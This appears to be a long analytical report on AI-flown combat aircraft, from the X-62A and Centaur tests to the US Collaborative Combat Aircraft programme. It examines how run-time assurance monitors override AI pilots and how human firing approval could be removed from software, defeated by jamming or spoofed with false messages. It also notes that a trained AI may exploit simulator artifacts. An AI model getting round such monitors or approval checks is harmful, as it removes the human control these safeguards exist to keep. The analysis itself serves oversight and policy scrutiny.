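The command could still strain the review process. Hegseth wants soldiers, engineers and companies to adapt their weapons in fast cycles, as Ukraine does. Under the 2023 directive, a substantial change to an autonomous weapon's algorithms or targets requires two new senior reviews, with six signatures in all. A unit that rewrites its drones' software every few weeks could not wait for these each time. The command would have to keep its changes small, get approvals broad enough to cover many versions, or ask for waivers. The easiest solution would be to loosen the directive,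 which the Pentagon is already rewriting.

### Whether the rules delayed any aircraft

No public evidence shows that Directive 3000.09 has delayed a particular aircraft. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. After the 2023 revision, officials stopped saying whether any had. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* quotes an official as saying in August 2023 that the process had started but the details were classified. A weapon may since have failed the review or waited a long time for approval without the public knowing.

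Misunderstanding of the directive may have caused some delay. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, writes that some Pentagon leaders treated the original review as a bureaucratic barricade against autonomous weapons. Horowitz agrees that many people inside the department thought such weapons were prohibited. If so, engineers and officers may have dropped ideas before anybody wrote them down as a programme. This is plausible, but neither author names a weapon it happened to. Horowitz also has an interest in blaming misreadings rather than the policy his office wrote.

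The better-documented delays had other causes. J-UCAS ended six years before the directive existed, and the Navy dropped UCLASS mainly over cost and mission.

The 2023 revision was meant to make it easier to get autonomous weapons approved. Programme managers who might have vaguely feared a refusal can use its flow chart, working group and lists of checks to find out how to get approval. Human Rights Watch warned that the added detail might help to speed up development. Seven months after the revision, the Pentagon launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. Kathleen Hicks, the official who started it, had also signed the new directive. She said these drones were not synonymous with autonomous weapons, but the rules evidently did not discourage her from buying unmanned systems on a large scale.

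The directive has probably affected how designers build aircraft more than when the aircraft arrive. A jet that attacks only targets a person has selected needs neither senior review, so a programme manager who wants to avoid delay has good reason to keep a person selecting the targets. The manager can still put most of the work into flight and mission autonomy, which need no senior approval however advanced they become.

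## The X-62A and other fighters flown by AI

Since 2020, several teams have shown how far flight and mission autonomy can go in a fighter. Much of the American work came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme that used dogfighting as its test problem. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) quotes the programme's aim as to "increase trust in combat autonomy". In a dogfight, two aircraft fight at close range and each pilot tries to get behind the other. Dogfighting suits software well because it is largely a matter of geometry and of what the aircraft can physically do.

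### Five to nil in a simulator

In August 2020, eight teams entered DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials with programs that flew simulated F-16s. Their programs first fought five programs from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and later one another, according to *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* (Host, 2020). The winner then fought a human pilot. The aircraft were armed only with nose guns, and the programs could not learn during the tournament.

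The winner came from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland. Heron trained it with reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions in a simulator and learns to favour those that earn a high score. *AI Versus Ace* puts the training at 4 billion dogfights, "equivalent to roughly 12 years of combat experience". The two figures are hard to reconcile, because 12 years contain fewer than 400 million seconds. The larger figure may count decisions rather than fights.

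Heron's program beat an Air Force F-16 instructor, call sign Banger, in all five of their simulated fights. Banger had watched the earlier rounds and tried to evade the program's aggressive attacks, but this only delayed each defeat. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that Banger never fired a shot.

The program had some advantages it would not have had in the air. It always had exact data on the position and movement of both aircraft, as Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) pointed out. Banger got only part of this information, through a virtual-reality headset, and flew with a joystick. The program also had not learned the rules that keep pilots safe in training, according to The Washington Times (2024), so it could make passes that a careful pilot would avoid.

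DARPA's programme manager, Dan Javorsek, was cautious about the result. In The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), he said that modelling and simulation was "doomed to succeed", and that the program might have exploited "some weird digital artifact" of the simulator. The contest showed that software could win a gunfight when it knew where everything was. The program decided when to shoot but never had to choose a target, because the only other aircraft was the enemy.

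### Twenty-one flights in the X-62A

DARPA and the Air Force used the X-62A, also known as VISTA, to test whether this would work outside a simulator. The aircraft is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft and can be flown by an AI. According to DARPA (2023), programs from four developers flew it in December 2022, using simulated weapons against simulated opponents. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, called this the first use of machine learning to control a fighter's flight path.

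In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacking ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* says the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* gives a speed of 1,200 miles per hour for these exchanges. If that was their closing speed, the jets would have closed a 2,000-foot gap in just over a second.

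During the campaign's 21 flights, only some of which were against the crewed F-16, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The changes show that engineers could keep revising an AI pilot between flights without restarting the safety work from scratch, though the line count is little evidence of how good the software was.

Two pilots aboard the X-62A monitored its systems, switched between the AI programs and could turn the AI off, but they never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Officials declined to say how often the X-62A had beaten the human pilot. DARPA's Ryan Hefron said the purpose was to show that "we can safely test these AI agents" in air combat. Without those results, the flights are evidence that an AI can fight close to a crewed jet without endangering it, but not that it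 fights better than a person.

Twenty-one flights without a takeover are only limited evidence of safety. If each flight had a one in ten chance of needing a takeover, the chance of completing all 21 without one would still be 0.9²¹, or about 11 percent.

ACE was meant to increase trust, but the lack of takeovers is a crude measure of the pilots' trust. A safety pilot may leave the AI in control because it flies well, or because the test plan requires waiting until the jet nears a limit. It would be more informative to know whether pilots could turn their attention to other work while the AI flew. Because trust is useful only if it matches the software's reliability, it would also help to know whether they stopped the AI when it was wrong and left it alone when it was right.

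In May 2024 the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, showed his confidence in the AI by riding in the X-62A while it chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). Two years later Valpiani, by then a DARPA programme manager, was more guarded, saying that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform, and how trustworthy it will be, in the confusion of real war (DARPA, 2026).

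### The program that overrides the pilot

Engineers cannot check in advance how a neural network will respond to every situation in a dogfight. Run-time assurance works around this problem with a separate, simpler program that monitors the AI pilot and takes over when the AI is about to break a safety limit.

The F-16 has long had a similar system for human pilots. Flying into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 deaths, partly because hard turns can make pilots disoriented or unconscious. Automatic ground-collision avoidance compares the jet's predicted path with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up without waiting for the pilot's consent. This override is hard to object to when the pilot is unconscious. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® AI and Autonomy* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014.

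With an AI at the controls, run-time assurance works in much the same way:

1. The AI proposes a manoeuvre, such as a hard left turn.
2. A monitor uses a simplified model of the aircraft to predict where this would lead, and whether the jet could still escape afterwards.
3. If the jet would stay within its limits and keep an escape route, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If not, a simpler controller flies a manoeuvre that engineers have prepared in advance, such as a level turn away from the danger.
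5. Once the jet is safe, the AI gets control back.

The escape route matters because a fighter cannot stop. Suppose a jet is flying at 200 metres per second straight towards a boundary it must not cross. In a level turn, its turning radius is

R = v² / (g tan φ),

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the angle of bank. At 60 degrees of bank, R is about 2.4 kilometres. The backup controller must therefore start turning at least 12 seconds before the boundary, and a little earlier to allow for rolling into the turn. A monitor that checked only whether the jet was still inside would act too late.

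Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a version they flew on the X-62A in September 2024, a year after the dogfights. Instead of switching abruptly, their system mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is e^(−βh), where h is the smallest margin the jet would have left if it began the backup manoeuvre now, and β sets how sharply λ rises as h shrinks. Far from any limit, λ is almost 0 and the pilot flies normally. As the margin shrinks to zero, λ rises to 1 and the backup takes over completely. At λ = 0.25, the jet follows three-quarters of the pilot's command and one-quarter of the backup's.

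The test covered 14 scenarios in five flights. A human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, which makes the flights a reasonable substitute for testing with an AI that misbehaves. In one test, the jet stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, as required. In others, it kept to its side of a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map, while the pilot tried to steer across it.

The system let the jet exceed its g limit slightly, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than they did in the model. The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. A mathematical guarantee of this kind applies to the model, so it holds for the aircraft only to the extent that the model matches it.

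Avoiding another aircraft is harder than staying above a fixed altitude because the monitor must also predict what the other pilot will do. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) showed run-time assurance steering a simulated X-62, flown by a neural network, away from another aircraft. Singletary and colleagues left avoiding other aircraft for future flights. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) dealt with this difficulty by assuming a planned flight with one other aircraft, no enemies and a safety pilot ready to take over.

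### Why lawful targeting is harder to write down

In principle, engineers could put the same kind of monitor between an AI and its weapons. Arkin's ethical governor was an early design for such a monitor. The table applies the idea to rules for flying and for attacking.

| Rule | What the monitor must know | Can it know this reliably? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay above a minimum altitude | Altitude, speed and pitch | Yes |
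| Stay inside a boundary | Position, heading and turning radius | Yes, while navigation works |
| Keep clear of another aircraft | Where both aircraft are going | Mostly, though the other pilot may turn |
| Fire only inside a permitted area | Positions of the jet and the target | Yes, while navigation and sensors work |
| Fire only with a pilot's approval | Whether a genuine approval has arrived | Yes, if the link is secure |
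| Attack only lawful targets | What the object is, and sometimes what the people there are doing | Often not |
| Avoid excessive harm to civilians | Who is nearby, and how much the target matters at that moment | No, since the second part is a judgement |

The backup manoeuvre is easier for weapons than for flying, because holding fire usually does no harm unless the jet is protecting somebody, while a jet that does nothing near the ground will crash. But it is harder to measure how close the jet is to breaking a rule about civilians. The monitor can get the jet's height from an altimeter, independently of the AI, but no comparable instrument detects civilians. If the monitor uses the same image-recognition software as the AI, it will repeat the AI's mistakes.

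One of the easiest rules to enforce is that the jet may fire only with a pilot's approval. A simple program could keep the weapon locked until it received a valid approval for that target, however capable or faulty the AI was. This would guarantee that a person had approved the attack, but not that they understood it. Run-time assurance is therefore better suited to enforcing human control over attacks than to replacing it.

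### A Gripen that cues its pilot to fire

Most modern air combat takes place beyond visual range, where a fight depends on when each side uses its radar and fires its missiles. In 2025 the German company Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested an AI called Centaur in this kind of combat. It flew a Gripen E, a fighter already in production, against another Gripen with a human pilot. Centaur was trained by reinforcement learning, as Heron's program was. It practiced by fighting copies of itself, and Helsing (2025) claims that Centaur can gain decades of virtual combat experience in as little as 24 hours.

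Three flights took place over the Baltic Sea between 28 May and 3 June. Once the pilot switched Centaur on, it used the jet's own sensors and controlled the manoeuvres, but the pilot could take back control at any time. The team varied the distance, speed and angle at which the fights began, and sometimes cut off data from outside the aircraft, according to Canadian Defence Review's *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E*. Testing without outside data is especially relevant to a jet that has to operate under jamming.

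Helsing describes Centaur's abilities as "human-level", but its announcement gives no score against the human pilot. The project went from idea to flight in less than six months, which is better evidence of how quickly companies can now put an AI into an existing fighter than of how well the AI fights.

Centaur did not fire. It signalled to the pilot when to fire, as Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets* also reported. According to Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* (2025), the companies present the AI as assisting the pilot, not replacing one. The pilot can therefore veto a shot even if the radios fail. But a pilot who has not flown the approach may have only a few seconds to judge from a display whether the target is right, after the software has already recommended the shot.

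### Real sensors and ordinary F-16s in 2026

The X-62A took longer to get real sensors. As of May 2025, it had not been tested with them, in contested environments, against uncooperative opponents or on missions other than air combat, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In earlier tests, its AI used simulated target data.

In April 2026 the Air Force fitted the X-62A with an infrared pod that finds other aircraft by their heat. The AI used the pod's data to steer the jet into position to intercept a T-38, a crewed training jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The company made both the pod and the AI, and its announcement does not give the number of failed attempts. Still, the test removed one of the main advantages Heron's program had in 2020, when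 it received the opponent's position without having to find it.

A second test that month used another company's AI on the aircraft and tried out safety rules that keep the AI within limits set by the user, according to Kohler (2026), in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The aircraft's next upgrade is a radar.

There is only one X-62A, which limits how much anyone can learn from it. DARPA and the Air Force have therefore fitted several standard F-16s with a kit that lets an AI fly them without changes to the jets' core software. DARPA announced the first flights with an AI in July 2026. The pilot uses a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA calls this "human-on-the-loop" testing, which here means that the pilot supervises the flying, not that the pilot can veto an attack. The next step is combat beyond visual range with several aircraft, which is meant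 to lead to pilots commanding teams of unmanned jets.

DARPA took about three years to get from the simulator to a dogfight with a crewed jet, and the X-62A flew on real sensor data almost three years later. Most of the work in between was technical and involved making the software safe to fly near people and connecting it to the aircraft. None of the flights involved an autonomous attack, so ethical objections to such attacks gave little reason to stop the testing.

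### Live weapons, civilians and deception

The X-62A's dogfights used no live weapons, and Centaur only recommended shots. In separate trials, unmanned jets have fired missiles, but a successful launch does not show that the software could have chosen the target.

The opponents were also colleagues, and everyone knew who they were before take-off. In a war, the AI or a person would first have to identify the other aircraft. An enemy might send decoys, imitate a friendly signal or work out which manoeuvres confuse the software. Javorsek's worry about the simulator applies here too, because an AI trained against predictable opponents may learn to exploit habits that a real enemy does not have.

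More training would not automatically fix this, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever the designers choose to score. Giving a program points for shooting down every other aircraft it meets does not teach it restraint. Designers could add airliners to the simulation and subtract points for hitting them, but they would have to decide how large that penalty should be compared with the penalty for letting an enemy fighter get away. That is a moral judgement made in advance, like the limits on civilian harm in Arkin's governor.

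*Up to Speed* (Strauss, 2024) reports that officials have said people will always oversee the use of weapons, and it gives the X-62A's safety pilots as an example. But those pilots sat in the aircraft, so jamming could not stop them from switching off the AI. The person overseeing an unmanned jet is elsewhere and has to switch off the AI over a link that could be jammed.

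## The US Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force is about to make this arrangement routine with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), unmanned jets that will carry missiles alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force has promised that only a person will decide to fire the missiles. Two designs are already in production, so the CCA programme is the best available evidence of what human control will mean in the next generation of combat aircraft.

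### Two designs and three targets

In June 2026 the Air Force ordered the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril. (The prototypes have a Y prefix, as in YFQ-44.) Trevithick (2026) reports in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* that the two drones will mainly fight other aircraft, and will also carry sensors farther forward than a crewed fighter would go.

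The U.S. Air Force plans to buy more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long run, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. In September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink added a goal of 500 by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026).

Factories could probably build enough aircraft for the Air Force to have 500 by the end of 2032. If it has 150 at the end of 2029, it will need about 117 more a year. If it doesn't have 150 until the end of 2030, it will need 175 more a year. Anduril's new plant in Ohio can build up to 150 a year by itself, as Aerospace America reported from a 2026 aviation conference.

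It is harder to predict whether the Air Force will still want to pay for them. In its 2009 plan, the Air Force expected a "loyal wingman" by 2020, so the CCA will arrive about a decade late. The Navy dropped UCLASS after senior officers had approved it. A production contract is much stronger evidence of a future purchase than a roadmap, but Congress still has to fund most of the 500 aircraft.

All three targets count aircraft. None of them gives a date by which a CCA may attack without a person selecting the target.

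### Tactics from one company, aircraft from another

The Air Force buys the aircraft and its tactical software separately. General Atomics and Anduril supply jets that already have flight autonomy. Mission autonomy, which handles the tactics, comes under contracts with six companies: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI.

A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), connects the two kinds of software. Any mission software that complies with it should run on any aircraft that also complies. In a simplified example, if a pilot tells a CCA to guard the northern side of a tanker, the mission software works out a patrol pattern and decides where to point the sensors. It then sends the resulting manoeuvres across the standard interface to the flight software, which carries them out.

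Anduril tried this division in February 2026. During one flight, a Fury's flight autonomy took it to the test area, where Shield AI's Hivemind took control and flew a series of set tasks. Anduril's own mission software then took over and repeated them. The same month, a YFQ-42 flew for more than four hours on Collins mission software, following commands from an operator on the ground, according to Military Times (2026).

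The companies are still competing. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI have contracts for the first of two six-month rounds, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It can buy a licence from any of the six companies at any time during the six-year contract. It will pay the full fee only if the software meets its users' needs, which it will judge partly by their feedback and by performance in combat. This is a sensible way to buy software, but it could give companies a reason to reduce approval requests if pilots find them a nuisance.

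### Who can change the rules after delivery

The CCA arrangement gives the Air Force more freedom to change how its aircraft behave. With most older aircraft, a government had to go back to the manufacturer to do this. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the service's fighter purchases, said in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* that the best algorithms could go quickly onto any compliant aircraft, whoever had written them.

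The Air Force wants to make such changes quickly. In 2022 Major General Scott Jobe described a squadron with its own coder and data scientist, who would reprogram an aircraft's behaviour between its first morning flight and its first night flight. Major General Heather Pringle, who then led the service's research laboratory, wanted to "code in the morning, fly in the afternoon", as quoted in The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say (Updated)*.

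The announcements of the contracts and the A-GRA tests do not specify which part of the system enforces human approval. How easily somebody could remove the requirement depends on which part enforces it.

| Where the rule might be | What it would take to remove it | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to crews | A new order | A commander with the necessary authority |
| Mission software | An update, or another company's software | The Air Force with any of its six suppliers |
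| The aircraft's own weapon controls | A change to the manufacturer's software, and new safety tests | The Air Force with the manufacturer |
| A separate electronic lock that opens only for a valid human approval | Reprogramming or replacing the lock on each aircraft | The Air Force, more slowly |

The Air Force would decide in every row of the table. If one company objected, the Air Force could turn to another, because it has six suppliers and a common standard. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 is also meant to prevent suppliers from blocking military uses of their AI. A refusal like Anthropic's would therefore have little effect on CCA unless all six companies refused.

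The architecture determines how quickly the Air Force can change a CCA's software, but not which changes it is legally permitted to make. An update that let a CCA choose its own targets would normally need two senior reviews under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09.

### The missile firing of July 2026

In July a YFQ-44 became the first CCA to fire a live missile, a radar-guided air-to-air AIM-120. Preparations had begun with flights carrying inert missiles to check how the aircraft handled. Engineers then used simulations to test the data link between the aircraft and the missile, to make sure the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely.

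Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, described the firing itself to Trevithick's publication and others in a statement. It went as follows:

1. The YFQ-44 took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California.
2. Anduril's Lattice software received a target track, which is a running estimate of where an object is and how it is moving.
3. An operator ordered the aircraft to attack that target.
4. The aircraft fired the missile.

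The target was digital, so the missile had no aircraft to hit. The test showed that a person's order could pass through the software to a real missile, but not that the missile would have destroyed anything.

The third step matters most for human control. The operator selected one target and the aircraft attacked it, so the Pentagon would call this a semi-autonomous attack. Before the order, the software can do much more than the X-45A's could in 2004, but the operator's role is about the same.

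The published accounts leave out the most difficult part of the second step, which is establishing that the track is an enemy. A track can have an accurate position but the wrong identity. In the test, everybody knew what the target was because the testers had created it. In a war, an operator would need enough information and time to notice that a symbol marked "hostile" was an airliner or a friendly fighter.

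Shushnar called the firing a "beyond-line-of-sight strike" but did not explain whether the operator or the target was out of sight, and neither the company nor the Air Force said where the operator was. The aircraft also used Anduril's own software, so the firing doesn't show that the approval step would work the same way with Shield AI's or Collins's.

D'Urso (2026) reports in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* that a YFQ-42 fired the same type of missile in November, again at a digital target, but from inside the fuselage rather than from under a wing. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, points out that carrying missiles internally makes the aircraft harder to see on radar, so it could survive closer to the enemy. Jamming is also most likely to cut the aircraft off from the person who approves its shots when it is close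 to the enemy.

### "Autonomously within pilot-defined parameters"

The U.S. Air Force's announcement of the July firing, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, contains two statements that seem to conflict. It says that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, as saying the tests confirmed that CCA can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

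Whether the statements are compatible depends on what "parameter" means. Suppose a pilot's display shows four unidentified or hostile tracks, A to D, and a CCA is flying 80 kilometres ahead.

On a narrow reading, the pilot chooses which aircraft to attack, such as track B, and limits how the CCA may attack it, for example with one missile, within the next three minutes, and not beyond a certain line. The "sequence" is everything between that order and the launch. The CCA flies to a good firing position, prepares the missile and picks the moment to fire.

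On a broad reading, the parameters describe the targets. The pilot might permit attacks on any aircraft that enters a certain area during the next twenty minutes, flies faster than an airliner and gives no friendly identification signal. The CCA then checks A, B, C and D, and anything that appears later, against this description. The pilot has decided what kind of aircraft to attack and where, but software chooses the individual aircraft.

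In a middle case, the pilot selects A and B as a formation and lets the CCA decide which to attack first.

| Reading | What the person decides | What the software decides | Pentagon category |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target | To attack B, and within what limits | Position, timing and guidance | Semi-autonomous |
| One formation | To attack A and B | The order of attack as well | Semi-autonomous |
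| A description | Type of target, area and duration | Which aircraft match the description, and when to fire at them | Autonomous |

If a fifth aircraft, E, appears after the pilot's last order, the CCA may fire at it only under the reading in the last row, and only if E fits the description. The other two readings rule this out because nobody has selected E.

The narrow reading fits the evidence better. It matches Shushnar's account, in which an operator ordered an attack on a particular track. It also matches what Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger, who helps manage these aircraft for the Air Force's combat command, said at the conference covered by Aerospace America. Software can identify threats and recommend attacks, but operators confirm that a target is hostile and authorise the release. (Borger cited Directive 3000.09 as the reason, although the 2023 text does not require a person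 to approve each attack.)

The broad reading is possible only if setting the parameters counts as the operator's "decision to release". Someone could defend this, since Horowitz accepts a decision made before launch as sufficient human judgment. But most people who read that a CCA will not use weapons autonomously would feel misled if the aircraft could pick E itself. The July test is also no evidence that a CCA can choose targets well, because an operator had already chosen the only target.

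Even under the narrow reading, some time can pass between approval and launch. Suppose the pilot approves the attack when B is 120 kilometres from the CCA and the two are closing at 600 metres per second. If the CCA fires at 60 kilometres, it does so 100 seconds after the approval. In that time B might turn for home, or an airliner might fly behind it. The pilot can cancel the order if the link works and somebody is watching.

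### What happens when the link fails

The Air Force also promised in the July announcement that an operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". No radio link can guarantee this if an enemy jams it. The promise makes sense as a rule that a CCA may not fire when it is out of contact, but the announcement does not state that rule or explain what the aircraft would do instead.

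The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's general policy on autonomy in weapons, required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned aircraft to be designed not to select and attack new targets after losing contact with their operators. The 2023 version's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has the same effect, because a weapon that started choosing its own targets would no longer be semi-autonomous.

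The consequences for a CCA depend on when the link fails.

If the communications link fails before the pilot has selected a target, the CCA is not allowed to attack. It could return to base, fly to a place where the link is likely to work again, or stay and use its sensors. Any of these would keep it semi-autonomous.

If the link fails during the 100 seconds between approval and launch, the definition alone would let the CCA complete the attack on B, because a person selected B. That person could no longer cancel the order, though, so nobody would have command of the aircraft "at all times". A stricter rule would make the approval expire as soon as contact was lost, but an enemy could then save an aircraft under attack by jamming the link.

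If the link fails after launch, the missile is already on its way, and it relies on its own radar when close to its target. Much the same happens when a pilot fires one from a crewed fighter.

The conference panel also raised the opposite problem, a link that works but carries false messages. An enemy who could imitate the operator could send a false approval for an attack, without having to make the software classify the target as hostile. A rule that requires human approval therefore depends on the aircraft's ability to tell whether the approval is real.

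A crewed fighter may be near enough to a CCA to use a short-range, directional link that is harder to jam than a satellite connection. But the nearer the pilot has to stay, the less the unmanned aircraft protects the pilot. The Air Force will have to weigh the more reliable link against the pilot's safety, and it may decide differently for a patrol near its own tankers than for an attack deep in enemy airspace.

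### Control from an F-22, and four aircraft in Florida

The Air Force has been shifting control of drones from operators on the ground to fighter pilots. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone, over a Nevada test range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). In the summer of 2026 both CCA designs flew beside crewed fighters, but the fighter pilots did not control them.

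In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44 in flight. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot gave high-level instructions, which the aircraft's software interpreted and carried out. The aircraft manoeuvred and performed simulated combat tasks. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) adds that only one collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) took part, and that the Air Force will at first pair CCA only with the F-22.

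A CCA has little to interpret when a pilot tells it to fly to a certain point, but if the pilot tells it to protect a tanker, its software has to judge which aircraft threaten the tanker. That is mission autonomy as long as the software only steers the aircraft towards the threat or recommends a shot. If the original instruction also counted as permission to fire, the same judgement would become target selection. Humans can therefore give high-level instructions and keep control over attacks only if approval to fire is a separate step.

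In November several CCA flew in formation for the first time, using Shield AI's Hivemind, and practised tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Software that coordinates a formation may also divide targets among its members. If so, a pilot who approves an attack on B would also need to know whether the approval covers one particular CCA or whichever is best placed.

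These tests covered different parts of an attack. The missile firings used a real weapon against a digital target, while in the F-22 test a fighter pilot gave the instructions in simulated combat. The next step is to combine more of these parts.

On 3 December the Air Force confirmed that its CCA had left Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for Emerald Flag, a large exercise in Florida. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that flight trackers spotted two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s. The trip was roughly 1,785 miles, and neither type can refuel in the air. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* calls the evaluations the largest so far. The Air Force had published no results by 5 December.

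Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, who directs operations for the unit working out how to use CCA, said in September that this would be the first live demonstration of the whole chain, in a small combined mission with crewed fighters. "Live" here means real aircraft in the air, not necessarily live missiles. Bartlett wanted to know whether the radio and "the button I push to say 'target'" worked, and he hoped the exercise would help pilots learn to trust the aircraft.

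A button marked "target" suggests that a person will designate particular aircraft, as in the narrow reading. But Bartlett mentioned the button only in passing and did not explain what the CCA may do after someone presses it. A separate problem is whether one pilot can press it responsibly for several aircraft at once.

### Turkey, Australia and China

Turkey's Kızılelma and Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat both fired missiles at real targets in late 2025, before the United States had fired one from a jet of this kind.

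| Aircraft | When | Target | Who authorised the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kızılelma (Turkey) | Late 2025 | A target drone, for one of its two missiles | Not identified in Trevithick's account |
| MQ-28 (Australia) | December 2025 | A jet-powered target drone | Reportedly an operator aboard a crewed radar aircraft |
| YFQ-44 (US) | July 2026 | Digital | An operator, location not given |
| YFQ-42 (US) | November 2026 | Digital | An operator, if the Air Force followed its own policy |

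The Turkish and Australian tests are better evidence that such an aircraft can destroy a target, but they do not show that it could have decided to do so itself. In all four cases the testers chose the target before take-off, so the software never had to distinguish an enemy from anyone else.

The Australian arrangement is the most informative about human control. The MQ-28 worked with a crewed F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A, a converted airliner with a large radar and a team of operators. One of those operators reportedly gave permission for the shot. An E-7A operator does not have to fly the aircraft and can see a much larger area than a fighter pilot can. But the E-7A is large and vulnerable, so it has to stay well back, which makes its link to the drone longer. The US Air Force plans to begin with an F-22 pilot, who will be closer to the drone but will also have to fly the fighter.

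The lack of a named decision-maker in Turkey's missile test doesn't show whether a person approved each shot. A ground operator could have done so, as with most armed drones, and a short account of the test could easily omit this detail.

Even less can be established about China. It displayed several unmanned combat jets at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but a parade can't show the rules under which they would fire. The narrow ban that China proposed in 2022 would allow its air force to fly a jet that chose its own targets within limits set by a commander. This suggests that Beijing wants to keep that option open, but it doesn't show what China's aircraft actually do.

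American officers often cite China when explaining why they need CCA quickly. Borger said that adversaries were building more aircraft and weapons, and that CCA would help to "claw back" the advantage the United States had lost. This is mainly an argument for more aircraft, but it would also support autonomous attack if the Air Force came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that Chinese jets no longer needed human approval to fire.

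### A built-in feature or a policy

The Air Force has so far included human approval in the design and testing of CCA. Engineers checked that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely before letting it carry a live missile. Crews can designate targets from the cockpit. Major Trent McMullen, an F-15 pilot who runs tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, told the conference that his team requires its AI programs, including the most advanced ones trained by reinforcement learning, to request permission before every simulated shot. His team flies the programs on two XQ-58s, unmanned jets about the size of CCA that stand in for it.

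By the time a program requests permission to shoot, it has already found a target, moved into position and selected the moment to fire, so only the approval is missing. If the permission step is a check in the mission software, engineers could make the program autonomous by removing that check or by having the software approve the shot automatically whenever certain conditions were met. Writing that change might take an afternoon, but showing that the result was safe would take much longer.

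Human approval in CCA is therefore best understood as a policy that the current design supports. The Air Force calls human oversight a "foundational principle", which describes an intention rather than a technical limit. Its generals have also tended to limit that commitment to the present. In 2022 Jobe said, "I'm not going to have this robot go out and just start shooting things", but he also said that the Air Force did not see a path "right now" to an effective aircraft that could do so while respecting American values and the laws of war. His statement leaves open what the Air Force would do if it later saw such a path.

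Investigators could tell that nobody could have intervened after launch with Russia's later V2Us because the drones had no modem. A crashed CCA's radios would not show whether it had needed permission to fire, since it would carry them either way. That would depend on its software and the orders for that day. The second-generation CCA that Horowitz imagines would also differ from the first in its software and orders, and because the Air Force buys mission software separately, it might not need new aircraft to make the change.

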